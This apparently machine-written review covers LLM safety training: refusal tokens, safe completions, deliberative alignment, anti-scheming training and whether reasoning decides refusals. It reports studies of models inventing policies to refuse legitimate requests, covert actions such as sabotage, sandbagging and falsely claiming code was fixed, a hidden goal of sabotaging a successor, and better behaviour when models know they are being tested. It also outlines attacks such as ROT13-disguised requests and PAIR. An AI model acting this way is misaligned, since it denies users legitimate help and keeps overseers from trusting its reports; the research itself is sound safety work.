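Imitation thus worked very well for Sel and colleagues but hardly at all for the reset token, probably largely because the tests differed. Sel and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, supplied the harmful text, so the model was in the same situation as in training. In the reset token tests, the model had to catch its own lapses, which may look quite different from the unsafe responses in the training data.

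The text of the examples matters as well as their format. Sel and colleagues found that a model trained on examples built in the earlier way won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. When the examples were built from that model's own good answers, the trained model won 49.4%.

Recovery training can also start from flawed reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) gave models the beginning of an unsafe chain of thought during reinforcement learning and rewarded them for reaching a safe answer anyway. These models eventually became safer than conventionally trained models on ordinary prompts too. But when every safety prompt came with a flawed beginning, the models did not learn to start reasoning safely. Setting k to 0 half the time, as Qi and colleagues did, guards against the same problem.

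### Do newer models still take the shortcut?

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a harmful answer and checked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. After 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates on one benchmark fell from nearly 100% to below 10% for several models, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, kept refusing for longer, but its rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test detects refusals by keyword, so it would miss a model that stopped giving the harmful answer without using a stock refusal phrase.

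Claude Sonnet 4 could still refuse, even after 500 harmful tokens. When Zhang and colleagues interrupted the harmful text with the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, it refused more than 95% of the time. The weights and the harmful text were the same with and without those tokens, so the difference comes from the format cue, because training had tied refusal to the start of a response.

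Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on recovery examples. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused 0% to 1.3%. But fifty updates on harmless instructions cut the trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues' other remedy, a loss that protects the first tokens, addresses this kind of damage. Recovery training increased over-refusal in Llama-2 but not in Gemma, which refused 14.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts before the training and 12.8% after.

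The 2026 evidence comes from older and smaller models. Lyu and colleagues used Llama models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest frontier model in any of these tests is Claude Sonnet 4, now 19 months old. Whether the strongest models of late 2026 take the same shortcut is still unknown.

### Refusal tokens

A developer can make use of the first token's influence. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on ordinary chats and about 10,000 refusals, with a refuse token or a respond token before each response. They also included about 1,000 contrast examples, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse.

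At inference, the software inserts the refuse token if its probability exceeds a threshold T. If the probability is 0.3, the model answers when T is 0.5 and refuses when T is 0.1. The developer can therefore change the refusal rate by adjusting T, without retraining the model. Control tokens in pretraining data also let a developer steer a model with a label.

Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate refuse token for each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in each category. The model should refuse everything except the near-misses in the last column.

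| Setting | Treats the model as a person | No definite answer | Incomplete request | Unsafe | Beyond the model's abilities | Harmless near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, no threshold | 85.2 | 85.6 | 88.8 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 11.6 |
| Category tokens, T = 0.1 for the first two categories | 90.1 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 89.2 | 11.9 |
| One refuse token for everything, T = 0.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 22.8 |

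Separate tokens let the developer raise refusals in two categories by 5 and 8 percentage points while leaving refusals of near-misses almost unchanged. With a single token, the same threshold raised refusals of near-misses from 13.3% to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues picked the threshold using the test questions, so it may work less well on new ones. The table also provides little evidence about harmful requests, because the model already refused nearly all of them.

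A response doesn't always match the token before it. A judge model classed 97% of responses after a refuse token as refusals, and 86% of those after a respond token as answers. In many of the mismatches, the model said it had no personal opinions but then answered the question.

An automatic rule can add these labels, so training on the same data with and without them isolates an effect of format. When the data included contrast examples, the single label reduced refusals of near-misses from 18.2% to 13.3%. Without contrast examples, the refusal rate barely changed (31.8% and 32.9%). The label helped the model use a distinction that the contrast examples taught, but it could not replace them.

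*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the label out as a line of text. The model first assesses what the user intends, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether this decision is correct for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless, and on whether a reply follows, so no judge has to read the reply. Across five tests, most of them with harmful requests spread over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary refusals and helpful replies from the same conversations reached 75.9%, and asking for the format in the prompt, without training, reached 66.3%.

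The gap between 75.9% and 90.4% reflects a change of training method as well as format. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence by removing one line at a time from a version trained with rewards from a judge model. Removing the decision reduced safety the most, leaving the model less safe against human-written attacks than the one they had started from. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less. A short commitment may therefore matter more than the reasoning before it, though a reasoning model's decision may already be fixed before it reaches that line. The safer model also refused more harmless XSTest prompts, 20.4% compared with 10.0%.

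### From stock refusals to partial answers

Training a model on refusals can easily make it refuse requests it should answer. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on ordinary chats refused 1.3% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Adding the 10,000 refusals to the training data raised this to 31.8%, and adding the contrast examples as well lowered it to 18.2%.

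Training on refusals can make a model refuse questions on unrelated topics. When Jain and colleagues added 2,000 refusals of questions about recent or undated events to the training data, the model refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this.

The shortcut is a plausible explanation for over-refusal. Thousands of examples raise the probability of the same first words, and unless other examples counteract this, that probability also rises after requests that merely look similar. But these experiments vary the number and mix of the examples but not their wording, so they don't show that stock phrases cause over-refusal. Refusals with varied wording might cause just as much.

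Developers have also begun to replace bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI calls its version safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with refusal training using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model, trained with refusals, fully answered the neutrally worded request but gave a stock refusal to the one that sounded more suspicious. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent rather than the danger of the answer.

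Safe-completion training lets the model answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline with a brief reason and suggest something else. For the request about the daughter's phone, the model could decline to help with secret tracking and explain how adults in a family can share their locations by agreement.

Supervised fine-tuning introduces these responses, and reinforcement learning then uses the reward

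r = h × s

where h is a score for helpfulness and s is a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.6. The helpfulness score counts good alternatives and well-explained refusals, so a model that must decline still has a reason to do more than repeat a stock phrase.

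Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data the same. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and about as safe on the others, except that it failed slightly more often on malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

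Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with concrete alternatives 3. The human ratings are more informative. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion responses and 87% of the refusal-trained ones as safe. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained response more helpful in 30%. The share of responses they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training.

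The gains were larger between two released models. GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, scored 9 points higher than o3 for safety on requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses to a set of biology prompts were also less severe, with 14.7% posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in many other ways, including architecture and general ability.

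Even the controlled experiment does not isolate the effect of format. A partial answer gives the user information that a refusal withholds, so the two express different decisions as well as different formats. The two versions also differed in their fine-tuning targets and their reward. Yuan and colleagues identify the reward as the main change, and the experiment doesn't show how much the new targets contributed.

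## Deliberative alignment: training a model to reason over written rules

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the developer's rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method for the company's o-series, which began with o1, a model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI blamed both harmful compliance and over-refusal on two features of earlier safety training. Models had to respond at once, however complicated the request, and had to infer the rules from labelled examples.

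### From rules to training examples

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It also needs prompts sorted into safety categories and a specification for each category. For the request about the daughter's phone, the category might be privacy, and its specification might include the rule "Do not help anyone track an adult in secret."

1. OpenAI puts the specification for the category into the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. The model reads both, writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and answers.
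2. A judge model that also has the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the specification from the remaining examples, which leaves the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write that reasoning and that answer when it sees only the request.
5. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge, which still has the rules, supplies the reward.

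People write the specification, but nobody writes or labels the responses. *Deliberative Alignment: Reasoning Enables Safer Language Models* argues that this helps in practice because fewer people are qualified to judge models' answers as the models improve.

Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method, also uses written principles, but only to produce training labels, so the model being trained never learns the text itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up OpenAI's method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought".

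### Why the rules leave the prompt

Suppose the reasoning in a training example contains the sentence "The policy forbids helping to track an adult in secret." If the rules were still in the prompt, the model could copy most of this sentence and might already give each word a probability of about 0.9. The push on each word, which is 1 minus its probability, would be only 0.1, and the model would mostly learn to find the right rule and copy it. With the rules removed, the model might give "adult" a probability of 0.05, and the push on that word would be 0.95. Because the model has no rule to copy, the loss can fall only if the weights change to make the rule likely given the request alone. Researchers call this context distillation.

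When deployed, the model writes the rule from memory, so the rule is in its context when it writes the answer. A developer could instead include the whole specification in every prompt, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* points out that long prompts slow the model down and that it may overlook the rule that applies. The prompt would need the rules for every category because live requests don't come already sorted into categories.

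Fine-tuning gives the model no reason to remember a rule that no chain of thought cites. The model can also "remember" rules that don't exist. For the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) ran an automatic deception monitor over 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts. It flagged 180, and in 91 of those the model had withheld something because of a policy it had made up. In one example, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that AI-written application essays were cheating, decided that it must not produce one, and refused.

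That is a rate of 0.09%, but the monitor checked for deception, so it would have missed a made-up policy that *permitted* something harmful. The error suggests that a model can learn to cite policies better than it learns their content.

### Results for o1

One of OpenAI's examples shows what reasoning can add to a stock refusal. A user asked how to take payments for a pornographic website in a way that the police couldn't trace to him. He wrote the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. The coded text contains none of the words that usually lead to a refusal. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the user's intent to avoid the police, cited the policy on helping people break the law, and decided to refuse. A model that answers immediately would have to do all of this before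 producing its first word.

The table compares the failure rates of o1 and GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main model without a chain of thought at the time. The rates were calculated from the scores in the system card.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, standard harmful requests | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe answers, harder harmful requests | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| Unsafe answers, toxic conversations from real users | 5.5 | 2.0 |
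| Refusals of harmless requests, standard set | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Unsafe answers, text with images | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, text with images | 52.0 | 4.0 |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, so it had not simply learned to refuse more. With images, o1 gave slightly more unsafe answers, but GPT-4o had refused over half of the harmless prompts. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, o1 did much better than GPT-4o. For each request, OpenAI counted only the 10% of disguises that worked best against the model being tested.

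These comparisons can't show how much the written rules contributed, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, also had large-scale reinforcement learning on general reasoning and time to think before each answer. OpenAI's ablations, experiments that leave out part of the training, provide evidence about the two training stages. According to the paper, supervised fine-tuning gives the model a "strong prior" for reasoning about safety, and reinforcement learning then refines that reasoning.

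The paper also reports strong generalisation to safety situations unlike those in training. The ROT13 request suggests how this could happen. Once the model decodes it, the message is an ordinary request of a kind seen in training, and the same rule applies. This explanation assumes that the reasoning influences the answer, but there is evidence that thinking rarely changes whether a model refuses.

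### Training against covert action

The o1 tests concern requests that a model should or shouldn't answer. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, applied the method to scheming, in which a model pretends to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. In these cases, the user asks for nothing harmful. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

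OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) includes a short version of the specification, which forbids covert actions and strategic deception and requires the model to report any violation. If the model is unsure whether something is a violation, it must assume that it is. If it can't do a task within the rules, it must refuse and tell a human. The model may not break these rules even for a greater good.

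The researchers trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a narrow set of environments that rewarded secretly breaking a rule. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately using different methods. These covered behaviour absent from the training, such as sabotaging useful work and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Nobody told the models to act covertly, but doing so would help them reach a goal.

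The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. On conversations chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. A typical deception in these conversations is saying that code is fixed when it isn't. OpenAI warns that it measured the two rates differently, but the reduction was about half on the more realistic test, compared with about 97% on the others.

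Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes the failures that remained. The model sometimes acted covertly without mentioning the specification, or even after discussing it. Very rarely, it made up a principle or badly misrepresented a real one, much as o1 had made up policies.

Two further experiments tested how durable the training was. In one, the researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then trained it on the specification. The training largely suppressed the goal, but the researchers still found situations where the model broke the rules to pursue it. In the other, they followed the anti-scheming training with more training on skills such as coding. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model began to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions.

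#### Did the models recognise the tests?

A model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. The share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% before the training to 4.5% after it, and o4-mini's share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. The researchers also edited the reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed thoughts about being tested and less often when they inserted them, so awareness of the test caused some of the good behaviour.

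The published rates put a rough limit on how much of the fall in covert actions could be due to the models' awareness of being tested. If o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in every one of the 4.5% of samples in which it mentioned a test, that would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. So stated awareness can't explain most of the change in o3, but it could explain about two thirds of the change in o4-mini. This estimate assumes that the averages cover the same tests, and it leaves out any awareness that the models did not write down.

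Like anti-scheming training, reinforcement learning on capabilities can make a model mention being tested more often. In a separate run with no safety training, these mentions rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in a change note that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it against the findings on evaluation awareness.

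### Detailed rules, example cases or plain refusals

OpenAI's targets combine a written rule, reasoning about the request and a decision. Work on open models helps to separate the effects of these parts. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of target by fine-tuning two eight-billion-parameter models on the same 500 hazardous requests. The first was a stock refusal. The second followed deliberative alignment, with reasoning over detailed rules for the relevant category. The third contained reasoning generated from a prompt that had only a simple rule, along the lines of respecting social norms and the law, and some example cases.

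They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies, and PAP, which wraps requests in misleading persuasion. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT.

| Training target | Llama-3-8B, PAIR (%) | Llama-3-8B, PAP (%) | Deepthought-8B, PAIR (%) | Deepthought-8B, PAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44.41 | 19.41 | 83.97 | 48.72 |
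| Stock refusal | 37.06 | 8.95 | 51.44 | 6.07 |
| Reasoning over detailed rules | 38.02 | 15.02 | 79.92 | 39.74 |
| Reasoning with a simple rule and cases | 30.48 | 12.22 | 78.64 | 31.07 |

Training on stock refusals gave the lowest attack success rate in three of the four columns, by a wide margin for the reasoning model Deepthought-8B. But Jin and colleagues found that it also made the models much less helpful on the harmless requests in XSTest. Reasoning with cases reduced helpfulness somewhat, but less than reasoning over detailed rules did.

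This result partly reflects the training set. All 500 requests were hazardous, so Jin and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how stock refusals would have done if the set had also included harmless requests that resemble hazardous ones. Including such requests reduced over-refusal in the experiments with refusal tokens.

Cases beat detailed rules in every column, although the gap is just over one point for Deepthought-8B under PAIR. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules makes a model focus on the listed hazards and neglect others. As an example of a request that needs context, they describe a teacher who asks for an attack on a simple website that the class hosts. A rule against writing cyberattacks would forbid this, but a case can show why the target matters. However, the cases change the content of the reasoning, so the results compare two sets of arguments in much the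 same format.

When Jin and colleagues put the detailed rules in the prompt without training the models, the attack success rate under PAIR fell from 84.0% to 55.8% for Deepthought-8B. But it rose from 44.4% to 78.3% for Llama-3-8B, which has no training in long reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also got worse. A model that reasons badly about rules can wrongly conclude that it should comply with a harmful request. OpenAI's recipe may work as well as it does because it starts from a model that already reasons well.

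Skill at reasoning does not by itself prevent unsafe behaviour. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training on mathematics or code, reasoning models used their reasoning to get around their own safety training. One strategy was to assume something innocent about the user. Given the request about the daughter's phone, such a model might decide that she had probably agreed to it.

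#### Reasoning without a rulebook

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) reduced the specification to a short instruction, added to each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. The model wrote its own reasoning and refusals, a safety classifier filtered them, and the model then trained on those that passed, without the instruction. For harmless prompts, the model answered as usual. The training targets included the reasoning for both kinds of prompt.

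They compared this with DirectRefusal, an existing method whose refusals contain no real reasoning, and with SafeChain, which uses reasoning and answers from a larger teacher model. The starting models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. In the table, the first three result columns give the share of harmful responses on three benchmarks, and the last gives average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

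| Model and training | HarmBench (%) | StrongREJECT (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, starting model | 68.44 | 66.45 | 52.80 | 5.20 | 44.95 |
| 0.6B, DirectRefusal | 43.85 | 11.82 | 36.30 | 83.60 | 40.62 |
| 0.6B, SafeChain | 58.64 | 72.84 | 49.60 | 0.00 | 39.86 |
| 0.6B, ThinkSafe | 40.37 | 33.87 | 37.95 | 6.40 | 43.97 |
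| 1.7B, starting model | 52.66 | 36.10 | 51.10 | 1.20 | 64.87 |
| 1.7B, DirectRefusal | 38.54 | 5.75 | 35.75 | 61.60 | 63.98 |
| 1.7B, SafeChain | 47.34 | 57.51 | 43.85 | 1.60 | 60.93 |
| 1.7B, ThinkSafe | 28.74 | 9.58 | 29.20 | 2.00 | 64.39 |

The smallest model refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts after DirectRefusal and 6.4% after ThinkSafe. DirectRefusal had the lower rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, but a model that refuses nearly everything will do well on that benchmark. Over-refusal after DirectRefusal fell as the models grew, to 32.0% at four billion parameters, still far above the starting model's 0.8%.

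The two methods also differ in their data and training settings, because Lee and colleagues ran each rival method as its inventors had specified. The gap therefore does not measure the effect of reasoning alone. It does agree with Jin and colleagues' finding, from different models and data, that small models trained on refusals without reasoning become safer largely by refusing too much, while models trained on reasoning are more selective.

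ThinkSafe also shows that a model can get much of this benefit without detailed rules. That is plausible for the requests in these benchmarks, which most models can already recognise as harmful. It is less plausible where the right answer depends on the developer's choice, such as how much detail to give about a dangerous chemical. The specification tells the model what the developer chose, which the model can't work out by thinking harder.

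### What the teacher adds and what the student keeps

In OpenAI's method, the model is trained on reasoning that it wrote itself with the rules in its context. Researchers with weaker models often train them on a stronger model's reasoning instead. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with seven open reasoning models as teachers and six students ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

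Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. When the teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter student learned to reason like a much weaker model and lost 48% to 57% of its score on tests of general ability.

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical account of why a teacher's text can do damage. Let p be the student's distribution over responses to a prompt, and α the share of its responses that pass the safety filter. Let p⁺ be the distribution that remains when the failing responses are removed. For any distribution r of acceptable targets,

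KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

If 80% of the student's responses pass, the first term is −log 0.8, or 0.22, and no choice of targets can avoid it. The second term is zero only if the targets have the same distribution as the student's own passing responses. A teacher of any size increases this term if it writes differently from the student. The student may almost never write an acceptable refusal, so ThinkSafe adds the instruction to refuse. That instruction also shifts the distribution, so the method is guaranteed to stay closer to the student only if the shift is small enough.

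A small divergence does not guarantee good performance, and the experimental results are mixed. Training on SafeChain's teacher-written data lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning accuracy by about four points and increased its rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT. Training on STAR-1, which is also teacher-written, slightly raised the same model's reasoning accuracy, to 65.02%. Teacher-written text can therefore leave a student's reasoning accuracy intact if it suits the student.

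#### Unsafe behaviour that survives

To study the harmful answers that their students still gave, Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. In many cases where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The student had learned to refuse such a request but did not do so every time. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues, reports a similar result for ordinary refusal training. Choosing the best of several responses made models much safer against unfamiliar attacks, so the models had relevant knowledge that the training did not get them to use consistently.

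To find out where the unsafe responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the same model before fine-tuning. The KL divergence between the two was lower, on average, over unsafe responses than over safe ones. Their internal states at the end of a response were also more alike when the response was unsafe. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe responses come from the original model, whose behaviour the new reasoning has not fully replaced.

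They used this to choose among the eight responses, taking the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. Across all the students and teachers, attack success fell by an average of 28.2% to 35.4% on three benchmarks, so a rate of 40% would drop to between 26% and 29%. Choosing at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after reinforcement learning, with average reductions of 21.9% to 48.0%, so that stage had not removed the old behaviour either. But the student has to write eight responses instead of one, and scores fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge.

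The link to the original model is a correlation. Fine-tuning mostly taught the students to write safety reasoning and refusals, so any other text they write, safe or not, might have changed little. Pathmanathan and Huang also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, which may have made the old behaviour more likely to survive. The finding still matters for the claim that deliberative alignment goes deeper than refusal training, because it shows that a student can reason about safety at length and then answer as the original model would have.

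### The cost of longer reasoning

Safety reasoning can take hundreds of tokens, while a stock refusal takes a handful, so the user waits longer for a response. The model must also do some of this reasoning about harmless requests, since it has no way to identify them in advance.

*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the share of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning that was about safety varied with the difficulty of an attack, using disguised requests at three levels of complexity.

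| Complexity of the attack | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Safety share when the model refused (%) | Safety share when the attack worked (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 371 | 55.1 | 27.2 | 9 |
| Medium | 712 | 41.9 | 18.7 | 36 |
| High | 1,096 | 24.8 | 6.4 | 58 |

The model wrote three times as much about the most complex requests as about the simplest, but a smaller share of what it wrote concerned safety. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model needs more safety reasoning to resist a more elaborate attack. They prove a version of this for a simplified model of attention. In their proof, a request mixes one harmful idea with k innocent ones, and the number of safety judgements needed to refuse it grows at least in proportion to k.

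The table alone doesn't establish that too little safety reasoning causes the failures. If a model is already going to refuse, its reasoning will contain little besides safety, whereas if it is going to help, its reasoning will mostly cover the task. A training experiment by Wei and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They taught models to begin with a safety analysis and rewarded them for matching its detail to the complexity of the request, while discouraging needless length. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68.7% to 5.6%. The reward also depended on the final answer, so the extra reasoning may not account for the whole improvement.

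### Which models use the method

OpenAI says it used deliberative alignment to align its o-series models. On its page for the o1 system card, it attributes o1's ability to reason about safety policies to this method.

OpenAI's descriptions of later models are less specific. In the system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, it says that reasoning allows the models to follow "specific guidelines and model policies we've set". The o1 card uses almost the same words, which suggests that the company has kept to the approach, but the wording describes a result, not how the models were trained. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI attributes greater resistance to disguised requests to "new robustness safety training techniques", which could mean many things. Anthropic has described a different use of written reasons, training its models on answers that explain those reasons to the user.

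## Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

Deliberative alignment trains a model to write safety reasoning and assumes that the model's answer will depend on it, but the loss does not guarantee this. The model in the earlier example refuses 82% of the time overall, and more often after sound reasoning than after any other kind. A model that refuses with probability 0.82 regardless of its reasoning would do equally well on any test that scores only answers, but improving its reasoning would not change how often it refuses.

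Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable to the degree that a reader can use it to identify aspects of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. Monitorability is the weaker requirement. If a model decides to refuse before it writes anything and then writes reasons for refusing, the reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor that reads it will still predict the refusal. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

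### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for signs that a model's decision to refuse or comply is already made when it starts to think. They gave 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless but suspicious-looking ones to four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A final response counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers judged it to be one.

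Ri and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. This state is a long list of numbers, and the classifier computes a score by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. They tested the classifier on prompts that were not in its training data.

They report its success as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three prompts that ended in refusal score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that ended in compliance score 0.6 and 0.2. The refusal has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

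Across the four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, and from 0.90 to 0.97 with harmful and harmless prompts pooled. The classifier's yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliant responses. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

A second classifier, used as a control, saw only the text of the first token and predicted the outcome little better than guessing (0.50 to 0.60 on the pooled prompts). For Olmo it scored exactly 0.500, as it would if all of that model's reasoning began with the same word. A classifier that read the whole request would have been a stronger baseline.

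The internal state may also contain something other than a decision, such as how dangerous the request looks. That information would predict refusals well even if the model had not yet weighed the danger against anything else.

### How early the outcome settles

To find out when the outcome settles, Ri and colleagues had each model reason about a prompt eight times. They cut each piece of reasoning off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final responses from each cut-off point. If a fraction q of the eight are refusals, then

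continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

averaged over the eight pieces of reasoning. It is 0 if all eight responses agree, 0.44 if one differs from the rest, and 1 if they split evenly. If every response were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875.

The measured values were below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning and fell further after that. The value would be 0.175 if all responses agreed at six out of ten cut-off points and one response differed at each of the other four.

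Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the reasoning mostly completes what the opening began. But a low continuation variance doesn't show that the opening has no effect. In the example of the daughter's phone, suppose four of the eight attempts begin by noting that the user wants secrecy, and all their responses are refusals. The other four begin by assuming an emergency, and all their responses explain how to track her. Every q is then 0 or 1, so the continuation variance is zero, even though the opening determines whether the model refuses.

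Agreement among the responses at the 20% mark also doesn't prove that they match the final responses. When Ri and colleagues varied how much of its reasoning a model could use before answering, most models complied more often the longer they reasoned.

Ri and colleagues directly compared responses with and without thinking, sampling 32 of each for every prompt. Thinking changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, but no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking, the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little.

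#### Changes of mind

Reasoning about safety often reads like deliberation. For example, a model plans to help, then writes "But she is an adult, so I should be careful". To test whether such changes of direction affect the answer, Ri and colleagues took 500 prompts, sampled four pieces of reasoning for each, and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the pieces contained at least one change of direction. Ri and colleagues then sampled 100 responses from just before each change and 100 from just after it.

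About 74% of the changes came when the outcome was already fixed, meaning at least 95 of the 100 responses from just before the change had the same outcome. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of all changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Some of these may have had a modest effect, because 100 responses on each side are too few to detect a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%. The changes with a significant effect moved the answer in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time, so reasoning does influence the decision in these models, but rarely.

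### An early signal and useful reasoning can coexist

Ri and colleagues accept that an early decision is not a fault in itself, since some requests are clear enough to judge at once. They cite two studies of ordinary reasoning tasks in which a model's answer could be predicted early from its internal state on easy questions, but much less so on hard ones. Their harmful prompts came from difficult benchmarks and were mostly disguised, but a model may still treat such prompts as easy. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of them, which suggests that it often didn't detect anything that needed deliberation.

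Predicting an outcome also doesn't show that the text in between has no causal role. In the parity task, the prompt fixes the correct answer, yet the networks in those experiments had to write the intermediate results to reach it. Likewise, an early internal state could make particular reasoning probable, and that reasoning could then produce the refusal. This argument has limits, because a weighted sum of one internal state could not compute the parity of several bits. If such a simple classifier can predict a refusal, the model already has much of the relevant information in an easily usable form.

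Ri and colleagues found that the written reasoning can affect the answer. When they began Olmo's reasoning with the words "Let's think about safety first", the success rate of attacks on it fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. In the experiments on covert action, editing o3's thoughts about being tested also changed its behaviour.

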